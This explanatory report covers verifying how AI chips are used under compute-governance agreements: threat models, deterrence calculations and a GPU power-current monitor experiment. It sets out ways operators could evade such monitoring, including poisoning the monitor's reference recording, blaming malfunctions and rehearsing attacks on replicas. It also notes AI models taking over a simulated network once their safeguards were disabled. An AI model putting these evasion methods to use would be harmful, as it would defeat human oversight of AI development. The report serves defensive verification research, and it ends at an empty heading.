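# Verifying AI Compute Use: From Working Components to End-to-End Tests Against an Adversary

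## What it means to verify how AI chips are used

Compute verification means checking what AI chips are doing without relying on the word of whoever runs them. "Compute" means computing power and, in practice, the hardware that supplies it, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which AI companies install by the thousand in data centres. Verification serves compute governance, the proposal that governments, or companies acting together, should limit or track AI development through the chips it runs on. Such limits require a way to tell whether people are keeping to them. Engineers have built and tested several devices and methods that could help, from sensors on a power cable to software that repeats a sample of a data centre's work. It is much less clear whether these parts would form a system that catches a determined cheat.

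Pressure to settle this question grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). TIME then ran a report on a small group of engineers whose technology could make slowing down possible (Perrigo 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). In September, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic called for a slower pace (McKay 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*).

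### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which a person can copy onto a drive and carry away. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control because they are physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor, so a regime can follow the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer counting chips to counting electricity, because electricity has so many other uses.

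Baker and colleagues also limit their scope to large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Developers of the most advanced models need that much computing, but a university laboratory does not, so rules set at that scale can leave it alone.

Compute becomes less useful for overseeing AI over time. Chips improve, factories make more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each one, so any given capability requires less and less hardware. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold indefinitely. They suggest that people could use verification to monitor the newest capabilities while others prepare defences against them.

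Chips do two kinds of AI work that the rules treat very differently. Training builds a model by running through data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests, without changing the weights. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging their adjustments, known as gradients, whereas inference on text sends comparatively little data in or out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it, so that a group can still answer requests but cannot usefully join a large training run.

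Training can include inference. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, much of the compute is used to generate answers, which is inference. Anyone writing an "inference only" rule has to decide whether it allows this work.

### What the rules would require, and why a report is not enough

The best-known proposal is an agreed ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations in any single training run. Scher and Thiergart use it as one of their worked cases, but warn that the size of a run is only a proxy for the danger of the resulting model. A stricter proposal permits no training at all on the monitored chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes this as establishing that the chips run only inference from permitted models, and thinks it is probably easier to check than a ceiling,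 though a ceiling would let some training continue. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives further examples, including a claim that the model in service is the specific one that passed certain safety tests. Other proposals divide a company's compute among different uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

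Baker and colleagues observe that most of the work in checking any of these rules is the same. The verifier has to find out which models, data and code the chips ran, then test them for the property the rule requires. They also concede that a perfectly verified rule may be the wrong rule. For example, a model can stay under a limit on operations and still be dangerous.

The easiest way to find out what the chips ran is to ask the companies using them. Dean and Larsen's baseline method has each company keep a database of its workloads and the GPU-hours each one consumed. Such records are useful where nobody gains much by falsifying them. But during a slowdown, each party would like the others to hold back while it carries on, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down alone, for fear of losing ground to less cautious rivals.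 Dean and Larsen judge their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown because of the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create.

The inspected party also cannot give inspectors full access. Model weights and training code are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and an inspector from a rival state is the person it least wants to see them. Neither side trusts the other, so a workable scheme has to reveal a narrow fact about compliance and keep everything else private.

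### Prover, Verifier and an example

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has agreed to run only approved models and only for inference. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so a 30-day month holds 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose also that a breach becomes consequential, meaning large enough to defeat the purpose of the rule, when 5% of that total, or 360,000 chip-hours, goes to forbidden work. The 5% is illustrative; a real figure would depend on what a developer could train with the hours. The operator could reach the 5% threshold by diverting 500 chips for the whole month or all 10,000 for a day and a half.

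This requires finer accounting than Baker and colleagues aim for, since 500 chips is far fewer than the thousands they are concerned with. But an owner who cheated at this level in eight such data centres would have 4,000 chips doing forbidden work.

The Prover is the operator that runs the chips and claims to follow the rule. The Verifier checks that claim without relying on the Prover's word. Baker and colleagues borrow both terms from computer security. A Prover may be a company or a state, and a Verifier may be a government body or a third party. In a treaty between rivals, Harack and colleagues note, each state may have to fill both roles at once.

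The Verifier must establish that the declared work is as the Prover describes it and that no significant work goes undeclared. Baker and colleagues reason that if both hold, all large-scale work complies. Declared work can be falsely described, as when the log shows inference on an approved model but the chips were training. It can also be accurately described but unapproved, as when the operator lists a model that never received approval and hopes nobody checks. Undeclared work may run on declared compute, the chips the Verifier has been told about, and be left out of the log. It may also run on undeclared compute, chips the Verifier doesn't know about, in the same building or in another country.

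On known chips, the search for undeclared work comes down to bookkeeping. Let *C* be the chip-hours available in the month and *V* the chip-hours whose use the Verifier has confirmed, idle hours included. The remainder,

*U* = *C* − *V*,

is the most that a cheat could have spent unnoticed. To rule out a consequential breach, the Verifier needs *U* below 360,000, which means confirming more than 6.84 million chip-hours, or 95% of the month. Idle time has to go through the same check as everything else, because "the chips were idle" is an easy thing to write in a log. Scher and Thiergart put the closing argument in these terms, that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, and they call it non-trivial for most ways of classifying work.

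Errors in *V* also reduce the margin. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error in a company's disclosures to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be a good result for a company-wide account of compute, but the same error in the example would be large enough to hide the whole breach.

The sum also assumes that *C* is correct. If the building holds 10,500 chips but the list shows 10,000, the extra 500 supply 360,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the records for the other 10,000 can still add up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the general point that a cheat can try to do prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors, whatever input to AI research a regime restricts.

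### From chip to verdict

Five steps lie between a chip and a judgement about its owner: inventory, capture, transport, evaluation and decision. Together they form the evidence chain.

Inventory combines the operator's declaration, records from the chip supply chain, and inspectors' physical counts into a list of chips and their locations. Every later step covers only the chips on this list. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspection could begin immediately, given access, with security cameras to make sure that the counted chips stay where they are.

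During capture, instruments record the activity of those chips. They might measure electrical current, monitor traffic on a network cable, or collect messages that the chip itself signs. This produces timestamped measurements to compare with the operator's own log of jobs. Baker and colleagues sort the possible sources of evidence into six layers, half of which depend more on people, such as whistleblowers, than on instruments.

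The records then have to travel from the racks to wherever they are analyzed, and arrive complete, unaltered and still matched to the right chips and times. The Verifier worries that the Prover will edit them on the way, while the Prover worries that someone will steal any model weights or customers' data they contain. Baker and colleagues suggest sending the records to a small computing cluster whose security both sides can confirm. A great deal of information can enter this cluster, but only a little, such as a finding of compliance, can leave.

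Evaluation compares the records with the log and the rule. In the example, the Verifier would check whether the activity fits inference, whether the model that ran is on the approved list, and how many chip-hours the confirmed jobs explain. One method is recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Evaluation produces estimates, with error rates, of how many chip-hours are confirmed, how many conflict with the log, and how many are unexplained.

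The decision step turns the findings into a verdict of compliance, breach, or undecided for now. It also requires the 5% threshold and some agreement on how often the system may wrongly flag an honest operator. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues list escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a temporary halt of the cluster or partial penalties. They treat enforcement, which means punishing a proven breach, as a separate job. Nuclear arms control also separates the two, since the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and mainly refers apparent violations to states.

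### What a successful test entitles one to say

Most of the experimental evidence in this field consists of component demonstrations, which are tests showing that one mechanism does its own job under the conditions of the test. Kimpson (2026) reports a strong example in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson measured the current feeding a GPU and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. The result supports the claim that this sensor and this model told training apart from permitted work in this set-up.

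End-to-end verification is evidence that the whole system, from chip inventory to verdict, would expose a significant violation by a stated adversary. For the example data centre, it would support the claim that if an operator with given abilities diverted 360,000 chip-hours to training in a month, the system would report a breach with probability at least *p*, and that it would wrongly accuse an honest operator with probability at most *q*. Making this claim requires values for *p* and *q* and a description of the operator's abilities.

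Showing that each component works does not show that the whole system works end to end, as Kimpson's experiment illustrates. The method needs a reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training while also raising no alarm on declared work. This can happen even when the sensor measures the current correctly throughout, because the method assumes that the reference recording contains only permitted work. A current sensor cannot ensure that, so another part of the system has to.

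Baker and colleagues reason that a rational Prover will cheat by the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the system's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. For example, if a sensor detects 99.9% of training but a chip count has only a 50% chance of revealing 500 unlisted chips, an operator can cheat by using unlisted chips and face a 50% chance of detection.

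Published judgements of whole systems are mostly forecasts. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that the layers built on chips and sensors would remain open to circumvention until research made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI described many of the approaches as not ready to deploy at scale in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Practical work has started, with Amodo building a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo also says that the startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work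 on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, until working verification tools allowed the data centres to restart.

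## Stating who the cheater is and what they can do

A detection rate is meaningful only for a particular kind of cheater. A system that catches two engineers acting alone may well miss a national intelligence agency, even if each diverts 500 of the 10,000 chips in the example data centre. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, in which they state what the adversary wants, knows, can access and can afford, and what the designers assume is secure.

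### What a threat model contains

A description of the adversary should start with their aim, because the aim determines how much they have to do. In *Part II* of a series on tamper-protected monitors for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that someone stealing secret data may need to compromise only one device, while someone evading a limit on chip use may have to modify thousands or even millions.

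The cheater's aim also determines how closely the cheating resembles honest work. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. In that case the chips, the model and the type of work can all match the declaration.

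The operator of a data centre starts with nearly all the access an attacker could want, since its staff can open the servers, move the cables and control the software. Petrie and Aarne list several kinds of attack, which need different access and break different assumptions. Resetting a usage counter inside a chip takes physical access and specialised laboratory tools. It breaks the assumption that nobody can alter the count, and the chip then reports too little work. Secretly linking two groups of chips takes access to the network equipment. It breaks the assumption that the groups are separate, so a training run can use both. Stealing the keys that authorise chips may require access only to the office that issues permissions, not to the data centre. The thief can then approve chips that the office would have refused.

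The last part of the adversary's description is its skill, money, knowledge and time. Security certification in Europe already scores most of these. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published through ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates attacks by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. An operator under inspection has an advantage on several of these factors, because the monitoring equipment may sit in its building for years. A sound design can let the operator know how every sensor works, but not which hours of work the Verifier will check.

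Finally, a threat model lists what is assumed to be safe. Kimpson's power monitor, for instance, needs a reference recording free of forbidden work. Every design depends on some assumption like this, and a test run under that assumption doesn't show how the design would perform against an adversary who can break it.

### A company, a smuggler and a state

When a company reports to its own country's regulator, Petrie and Aarne expect it to cheat only if it can avoid detection. Few people can know about the scheme, because any employee might turn whistleblower. If inspectors check chips at random, the company also has to make its tampering hard to spot, or confine it to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost, which would be hard to do with 500 chips. Its better options look innocent, such as exploiting a software flaw that anyone might have overlooked or an ambiguity in how the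 monitor classifies work. Such schemes can still involve a fair number of people. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

A smuggler who evades export controls, the rules that bar sales of advanced chips to certain countries, has declared nothing, so the Verifier has no log to compare with measurements and no building to inspect. Any safeguard has to be built into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) covers safeguards of this type, which keep a chip from working without authorisation. Its main adversary is a secret, non-state project with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. This group can take chips apart in its own laboratory and ruin some of them while it learns, but a method that takes weeks of delicate work per chip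 is of little use if the group has to repeat it 10,000 times.

A state working with its own companies avoids many of these limits. In Cankaya's worst case, the Prover is a government and all its domestic companies acting together, with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. The regulator that would otherwise investigate the companies is helping them. Petrie and Aarne think such an operation could involve hundreds of specialists, though foreign intelligence services and random inspections would still constrain it. They also warn that the state might have helped to design or manufacture the monitoring hardware, giving it a chance to plant a subtle weakness in advance.

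*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets different standards for these adversaries. Against those weaker than a state, protection is good enough if breaking it costs more than obeying the rule. Against a state, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The paper treats a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger from states, because it can spread through an entire production run.

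### What the MIRI proposal takes to be safe

In Cankaya's design, the cheater is the state working with its companies. Devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of the traffic, and the Verifier would later choose random samples for checking. The paper sets out what the two sides would have to watch, what they could inspect occasionally, and what they should never trust.

Things that need continuous monitoring include who enters or leaves the data centre, which devices they handle, the outer perimeter, and the cabling of the Verifier's equipment. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, which could carry data out while bypassing the monitored cable. The sensors would send the Verifier only an alarm.

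Other things need only occasional random inspection. Inspectors would check that the sensors for stray signals behave as specified, confirm who made each device, and examine any tamper-evident seals and the simple optical parts that control where data can flow. For example, a basic fibre splitter, which copies the light in one cable into two, is made of fused glass strands, so both sides can look at it under a microscope.

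Cankaya would not trust a chip, even after thorough inspection, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it at home. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits, by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would trust software only if the party relying on it had written it at home or could prove mathematically that it is correct. Cankaya also would not rest the system on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's operator, because its security depends on the manufacturer's supply chain.

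Cankaya treats the Verifier as a potential cheat too. The Verifier may also be a government working with its companies, and they may want the Prover's secrets. Verification would place the Verifier's equipment inside the Prover's data centre. The equipment might hide stolen data in the fingerprints it sends out or leak it through some physical signal, or the Verifier might recruit an inspector or a guard. If the threat model left this out, a system could pass even though no Prover would agree to install it. Cankaya proposes giving the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier's devices send, and letting the Prover require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

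All this describes a system that is already running. Cankaya leaves its secure installation out of scope and assumes that the monitored chips can communicate only through the monitored link. Undeclared compute needs a different check. Cankaya also calls the threat model "under-developed" and asks security experts for help, including with the question of how large a covert violation would have to be to matter. The 5% threshold in the example is only an assumption about this. Until the parties to an agreement settle on a threshold, they can't say whether a system that misses 300,000 chip-hours has failed.

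### When the risk of detection is enough

Cankaya argues that making every violation physically impossible is the wrong goal for the Verifier, even against a powerful state, because a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to appear to be keeping it.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formally defines this kind of cheater. A covert adversary is willing to break any rule, but only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. The paper studies protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol, though some may snoop, or that a cheater will do anything. Protocols built on the first assumption give weak protection, and those built on the second were rarely efficient enough to use.

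Their definition includes a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. An adversary can still cheat successfully, but risks being caught. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, with a matching setting elsewhere in the protocol, give ε = 1/2, and ten give about 9/10.

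Cankaya applies the idea to arms control. Let *G* be what the operator gains by cheating, *L* the loss it suffers if caught, and *d* the probability of detection, given that it cheats. On average, cheating pays *G* − *dL*. A calculating operator will stay honest when

*d* × *L* > *G*.

If the loss is four times the gain (*L* = 4*G*), *d* must exceed 25%, assuming that a cheater who is caught still keeps the gain. If detection also removes the gain, as in Aumann and Lindell's strictest version, the condition becomes *d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*), and *d* must exceed only 20%.

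A few random checks can reach these figures. In the example, a consequential breach takes up 5% of the month's chip-hours, so checking one randomly chosen chip-hour has a 5% chance of exposing it. Six independent checks, covering six of the 7.2 million chip-hours, have a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance. This calculation relies on three favourable assumptions: the forbidden hours are among those the Verifier can choose, the operator cannot predict the choice, and each check always recognises forbidden work.

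However, nobody can measure *G* and *L* with much confidence. A government might believe that a secret lead in AI would be worth more than any penalty it could face. In that case *G* is larger than *L*, and even certain detection would not deter the government. Aumann and Lindell state the probability of detection and leave users to judge whether it is high enough, rather than assuming that cheats will put avoiding detection above everything else.

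Deterrence through detection also fails against a state that decides to break an agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne treat this as a separate case, in which thousands of experts might work on disabling the controls. An enclosure that reveals tampering is useful against a covert cheat, but a state that is no longer hiding its violation will open it anyway. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before anyone can get around the controls, so that a promise about future use holds.

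### Malfunctions as an excuse

Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, the protocol may name a party as a cheat only if that party did cheat, a guarantee that real monitoring equipment lacks. They explain the difficulty with a coin toss. An adversary might rig the coin so that heads comes up twice as often as tails, but a single toss that lands on heads doesn't prove cheating, because a fair coin lands on heads half the time.

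Data centres produce many such ambiguous results. When a recorded fingerprint fails to match, Cankaya notes, the cause may be an attempt to cheat, a stray cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. An operator who knows this can blame a malfunction. Let *f* be the fraction of detections that the operator can explain away. Only the rest lead to a penalty, so the condition for deterrence becomes

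*d* × (1 − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

If *L* = 4*G* and the operator can explain away half of all detections, *d* must exceed 50% instead of 25%. In the sampling example, this raises the number of checks from six to 14. If the operator can explain away three-quarters, *d* would have to exceed 100%, so no sensor could deter the cheating. Better diagnosis of faults can therefore help as much as better detection. For instance, cutting *f* from a half to a quarter lowers the required *d* from 50% to about 33%.

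The Verifier cannot treat every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean accusing honest operators daily, and the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya also cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Before the system goes live, engineers have to test it until they know its typical false alarms and what causes them, and the parties have to agree on a series of steps for resolving alarms. Each step should disclose more than the last, and the series should reliably end in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify what those steps would be.

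Cryptographers have worked on the related problem of how to convince an outsider that someone cheated. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the honest party may know that the other side cheated but be unable to prove it to a judge. *Calling out cheaters* extends the model so that the honest party receives a certificate it can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Such a certificate would help if the evidence consisted entirely of protocol messages. It helps less with a physical sensor, because a signature can prove what the sensor recorded but not why the reading was odd.

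A dishonest Verifier could also use malfunctions as cover. It could make its equipment fail on purpose and use the pattern of failures to send secrets out of the building, one bit per failure. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults are normal, and to investigate if there are more.

### Practising on a copy

Random checks deter a covert adversary partly because one mistake is enough to expose it. This deterrent is weaker if the adversary can practice first, and Cankaya concedes that a state could build a replica of the verification equipment, try out attacks in secret, and use only those that work reliably.

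*d* should therefore be the detection rate for the best attack that the adversary can find and perfect. Suppose that testers try 20 attacks and the system catches 18. The average detection rate is 90%, but a state that has rehearsed the same attacks will choose one of the two that got through. If that attack works every time, *d* is close to zero. The best attack available depends on the adversary's time and equipment, which is another reason for a threat model to state how much of each the adversary has.

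Cankaya replies that the attacker still faces a hard task after rehearsing. The attacker has to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt, and keep the Verifier's devices producing believable records, because missing records would raise an alarm. Some parts of the system are also difficult to copy. The attacker can build a replica of a sensor, but it can't use the replica to find out which samples the Verifier will choose next month or whether one of its own engineers will talk.

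### How capable the attacker is, and how long the answer lasts

Terms such as "sophisticated attacker" are too vague to test against. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models, defines five levels of operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

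| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
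| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with state support | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers can do at the lower three levels than at OC4 and OC5, which matter most in a treaty between rival states.

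The scale also needs adjusting for compute verification. RAND's attackers are trying to get into an organisation, and outsiders at the lowest three levels start with no access to it, whereas a Prover owns the building. A company with a modest budget may therefore manage things that would be difficult for a much richer outsider. The smuggling project with $1 billion does not fit the scale neatly either, because it has the budget of OC5 but no state to provide legal cover or intercept communications. Stating access and resources separately is safer than giving a single level.

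Any such rating also goes out of date. RAND warns that its estimates describe what was feasible at the time, and that some could change substantially. Such changes can happen quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that these two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that helped them, including no human or AI response to the intrusion, software patches from before September 2026, and a configuration error that gave them a better starting position than intended.

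A defender who had tested that network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a perfect score, and that score would have become worthless even though the network had not changed. A test result for a verification system therefore needs a date and a description of the testers' tools, and the Verifier has to repeat the test as those tools improve.

### The cloud provider as a witness

Even a reliable source of evidence can become useless when the threat model changes. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that under domestic regulation these companies could verify how their customers use the chips. Suppose a developer rents all 10,000 chips in the example. The cloud provider has its own records of which chips the developer used and for how long, and the developer cannot edit them. If the threat model is a developer cheating alone, these records give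 the regulator independent evidence.

Now suppose the Verifier is a rival state, and the developer's government directs both the developer and the cloud provider. The provider is now part of the Prover. Its records may be as accurate as before, but the Verifier has no reason to believe them, because they come from the party being inspected. Petrie and Aarne think that in an international agreement there may be no intermediary that every side would trust with such a close view of its AI work.

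## Measuring power: a working sensor and what its results leave open

A sensor on a power cable can belong to the Verifier, unlike a cloud provider's records. It measures the electricity a chip draws without relying on the operator's software. Several research groups tested this approach in 2026 and found that current reveals a good deal about what a chip is doing, but their results differ on how much a Verifier could safely conclude from it.

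### Why different work draws different current

A chip draws current as its circuits switch, so the amount depends on which circuits the work uses and how heavily it uses them. Even an idle chip draws some current. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 GPU at 63 watts before any program had loaded and at 96 watts just after a heavy calculation.

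Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the arithmetic units wait while the chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as shorter than decode and more power-intensive. *AIMeter* (2025) reports a test with a language model on one Nvidia A800 in which prefill peaked nearly 90 watts above decode.

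Training repeats three steps. A forward pass runs data through the model, a backward pass works back through the calculations to find how each weight should change, and an update applies those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report that the update is the most recognisable step. They expect memory speed to limit it, which would explain why the current briefly goes quiet.

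Chips that train together also stop computing while they exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100's power then drops by about 80% within milliseconds. The power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might therefore swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

An inspector can measure these changes from outside with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a cable. Changes in the cable's current alter the magnetic field around it, and the changing field induces a voltage in the coil. The coil needs no electrical contact with the GPU and no software on it. The coil in Kimpson's experiment responds to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second but not to a steady current, so it suits recognising a pattern of work but can't measure how much electricity the work used.

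### The experiment on one GPU

Kimpson clamped the coil to the auxiliary power cables of one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU that Amodo hosts for this kind of research. The recordings cover 62 runs and last 23.4 hours in total. Every AI run used the same small language model, which has 168 million parameters (weights), whereas leading models have many billions.

The method checks whether the chip is doing what the operator declared, and it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, including measures of how its energy was spread across frequencies. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learned the range of permitted work, which consisted of prefill, decode and idling. It scores a new window by how easily a series of random splits separates it from the permitted examples, and a high score means the window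 is unusual.

The threshold was the score that 95% of windows in a separate set of permitted recordings fell below. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that one odd window would not trigger it.

The monitor's detection rate was at least 99.9% under all five disguises, but this rate counts only windows that contained a complete training step. It was measured on recordings from the development period.

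A stricter trial used recordings from a separate day. It included 188 complete episodes of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, hidden among permitted inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

An alarm means that the work was undeclared, but undeclared work isn't necessarily forbidden. When the GPU ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The operator might have a legitimate explanation for such work, so an alarm can prompt an investigation but can't prove a violation.

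### A bad reference can fail loudly or silently

All these results depend on the reference, which here means both sets of permitted recordings. Kimpson made those recordings honestly, but in an inspection they would come from the operator's chips while the operator controlled the software.

If the reference leaves out some permitted work, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. When Kimpson built one reference from decode alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. That made it useless, but the inspectors would know that something was wrong.

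A small change hid the failure: Kimpson kept the algorithm fitted to decode alone but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The algorithm scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors could make the same mistake without anyone cheating.

An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by including training in the reference, which is meant to contain only permitted work. This requires control of the software during the recording, but no access to the sensor. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs altogether. The threshold sits just below the most unusual 5% of the reference, and 18 windows make up 5% of the enlarged set.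 The training windows therefore filled the range above the threshold and raised it to their own level.

Including training in the recordings that define normal work has a similar effect, because the algorithm learns to treat training as normal. With 50 windows of training added to 680 windows of normal work, the monitor flagged no part of a later run that trained all of a model's weights.

Inspectors can test for some of these failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would catch the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. But after Kimpson added the 18 windows, the monitor missed the disguised run while still flagging more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test with undisguised training would not reveal the failure. The test has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as the hidden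 training would.

The step that supplies the detector's reference can therefore be unsound even if the detector itself is sound. Kimpson wants inspectors to witness the reference being recorded while the operator cannot train models. That might mean controlling the software or checking the results of the work.

Inspectors could instead record permitted work on the Verifier's own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. The operator would then have no control over the recording, but the patterns in electrical current would have to match from one chip to another. Kimpson tested only one GPU, so those results don't establish whether they do. Even on that GPU, a short reference recorded on one day flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, so a reference has to cover several sessions.

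### What 188 out of 188 means

With no misses in 188 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, the 95% upper bound. If the miss rate is *m* and the episodes are independent, the probability of detecting all 188 is (1 − *m*)¹⁸⁸, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 1.6%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

The bound is somewhat optimistic because the episodes all came from one GPU on one day, so they weren't fully independent. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections after checking that the monitor was mostly quiet between episodes. Without those 47 episodes, the bound rises to 2.1%.

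It also covers only disguises like the one tested. In all 188 episodes, training alternated with permitted inference. For that disguise, even a 1.6% miss rate would be harmless. An operator who spent 360,000 chip-hours on training in four-minute episodes would need 5.4 million episodes, and the monitor would miss fewer than 90,000 of them. The danger is a different disguise that works every time, which the 188 detections do not rule out.

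### One alarm in 8.8 hours, on 10,000 chips

A single alarm in a working day sounds manageable. But if the same rate applied independently to each of the 10,000 chips in the example data centre, inspectors would receive

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,140 alarms an hour,

or about 820,000 in a 30-day month. They could not investigate each one, and the operator could blame a malfunction for any that mattered.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one event. If alarms are random and independent, the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 6,300 an hour. A commercial data centre would also be much busier than the test GPU, which adds to the uncertainty. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm occurred, and spent less than half an hour on decode. Kimpson's 95% upper bound for decode alone is 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, so the experiment can't rule out 63,000 an hour across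 the building. It did not measure the alarm rate for prefill on the test day.

Measuring how long each chip spends in alarm would help more than counting alarms. On the idle recordings, the upper estimate for time spent in false alarm was about 0.1%, equivalent to 10 of the 10,000 chips at any moment. If 500 chips were training all month, nearly all 500 would be in alarm at once. Inspectors could easily see that difference if false alarms on different chips had different causes. But a software update that changed the current on every chip together could set off thousands of false alarms for an honest operator.

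### Other detectors and harder disguises

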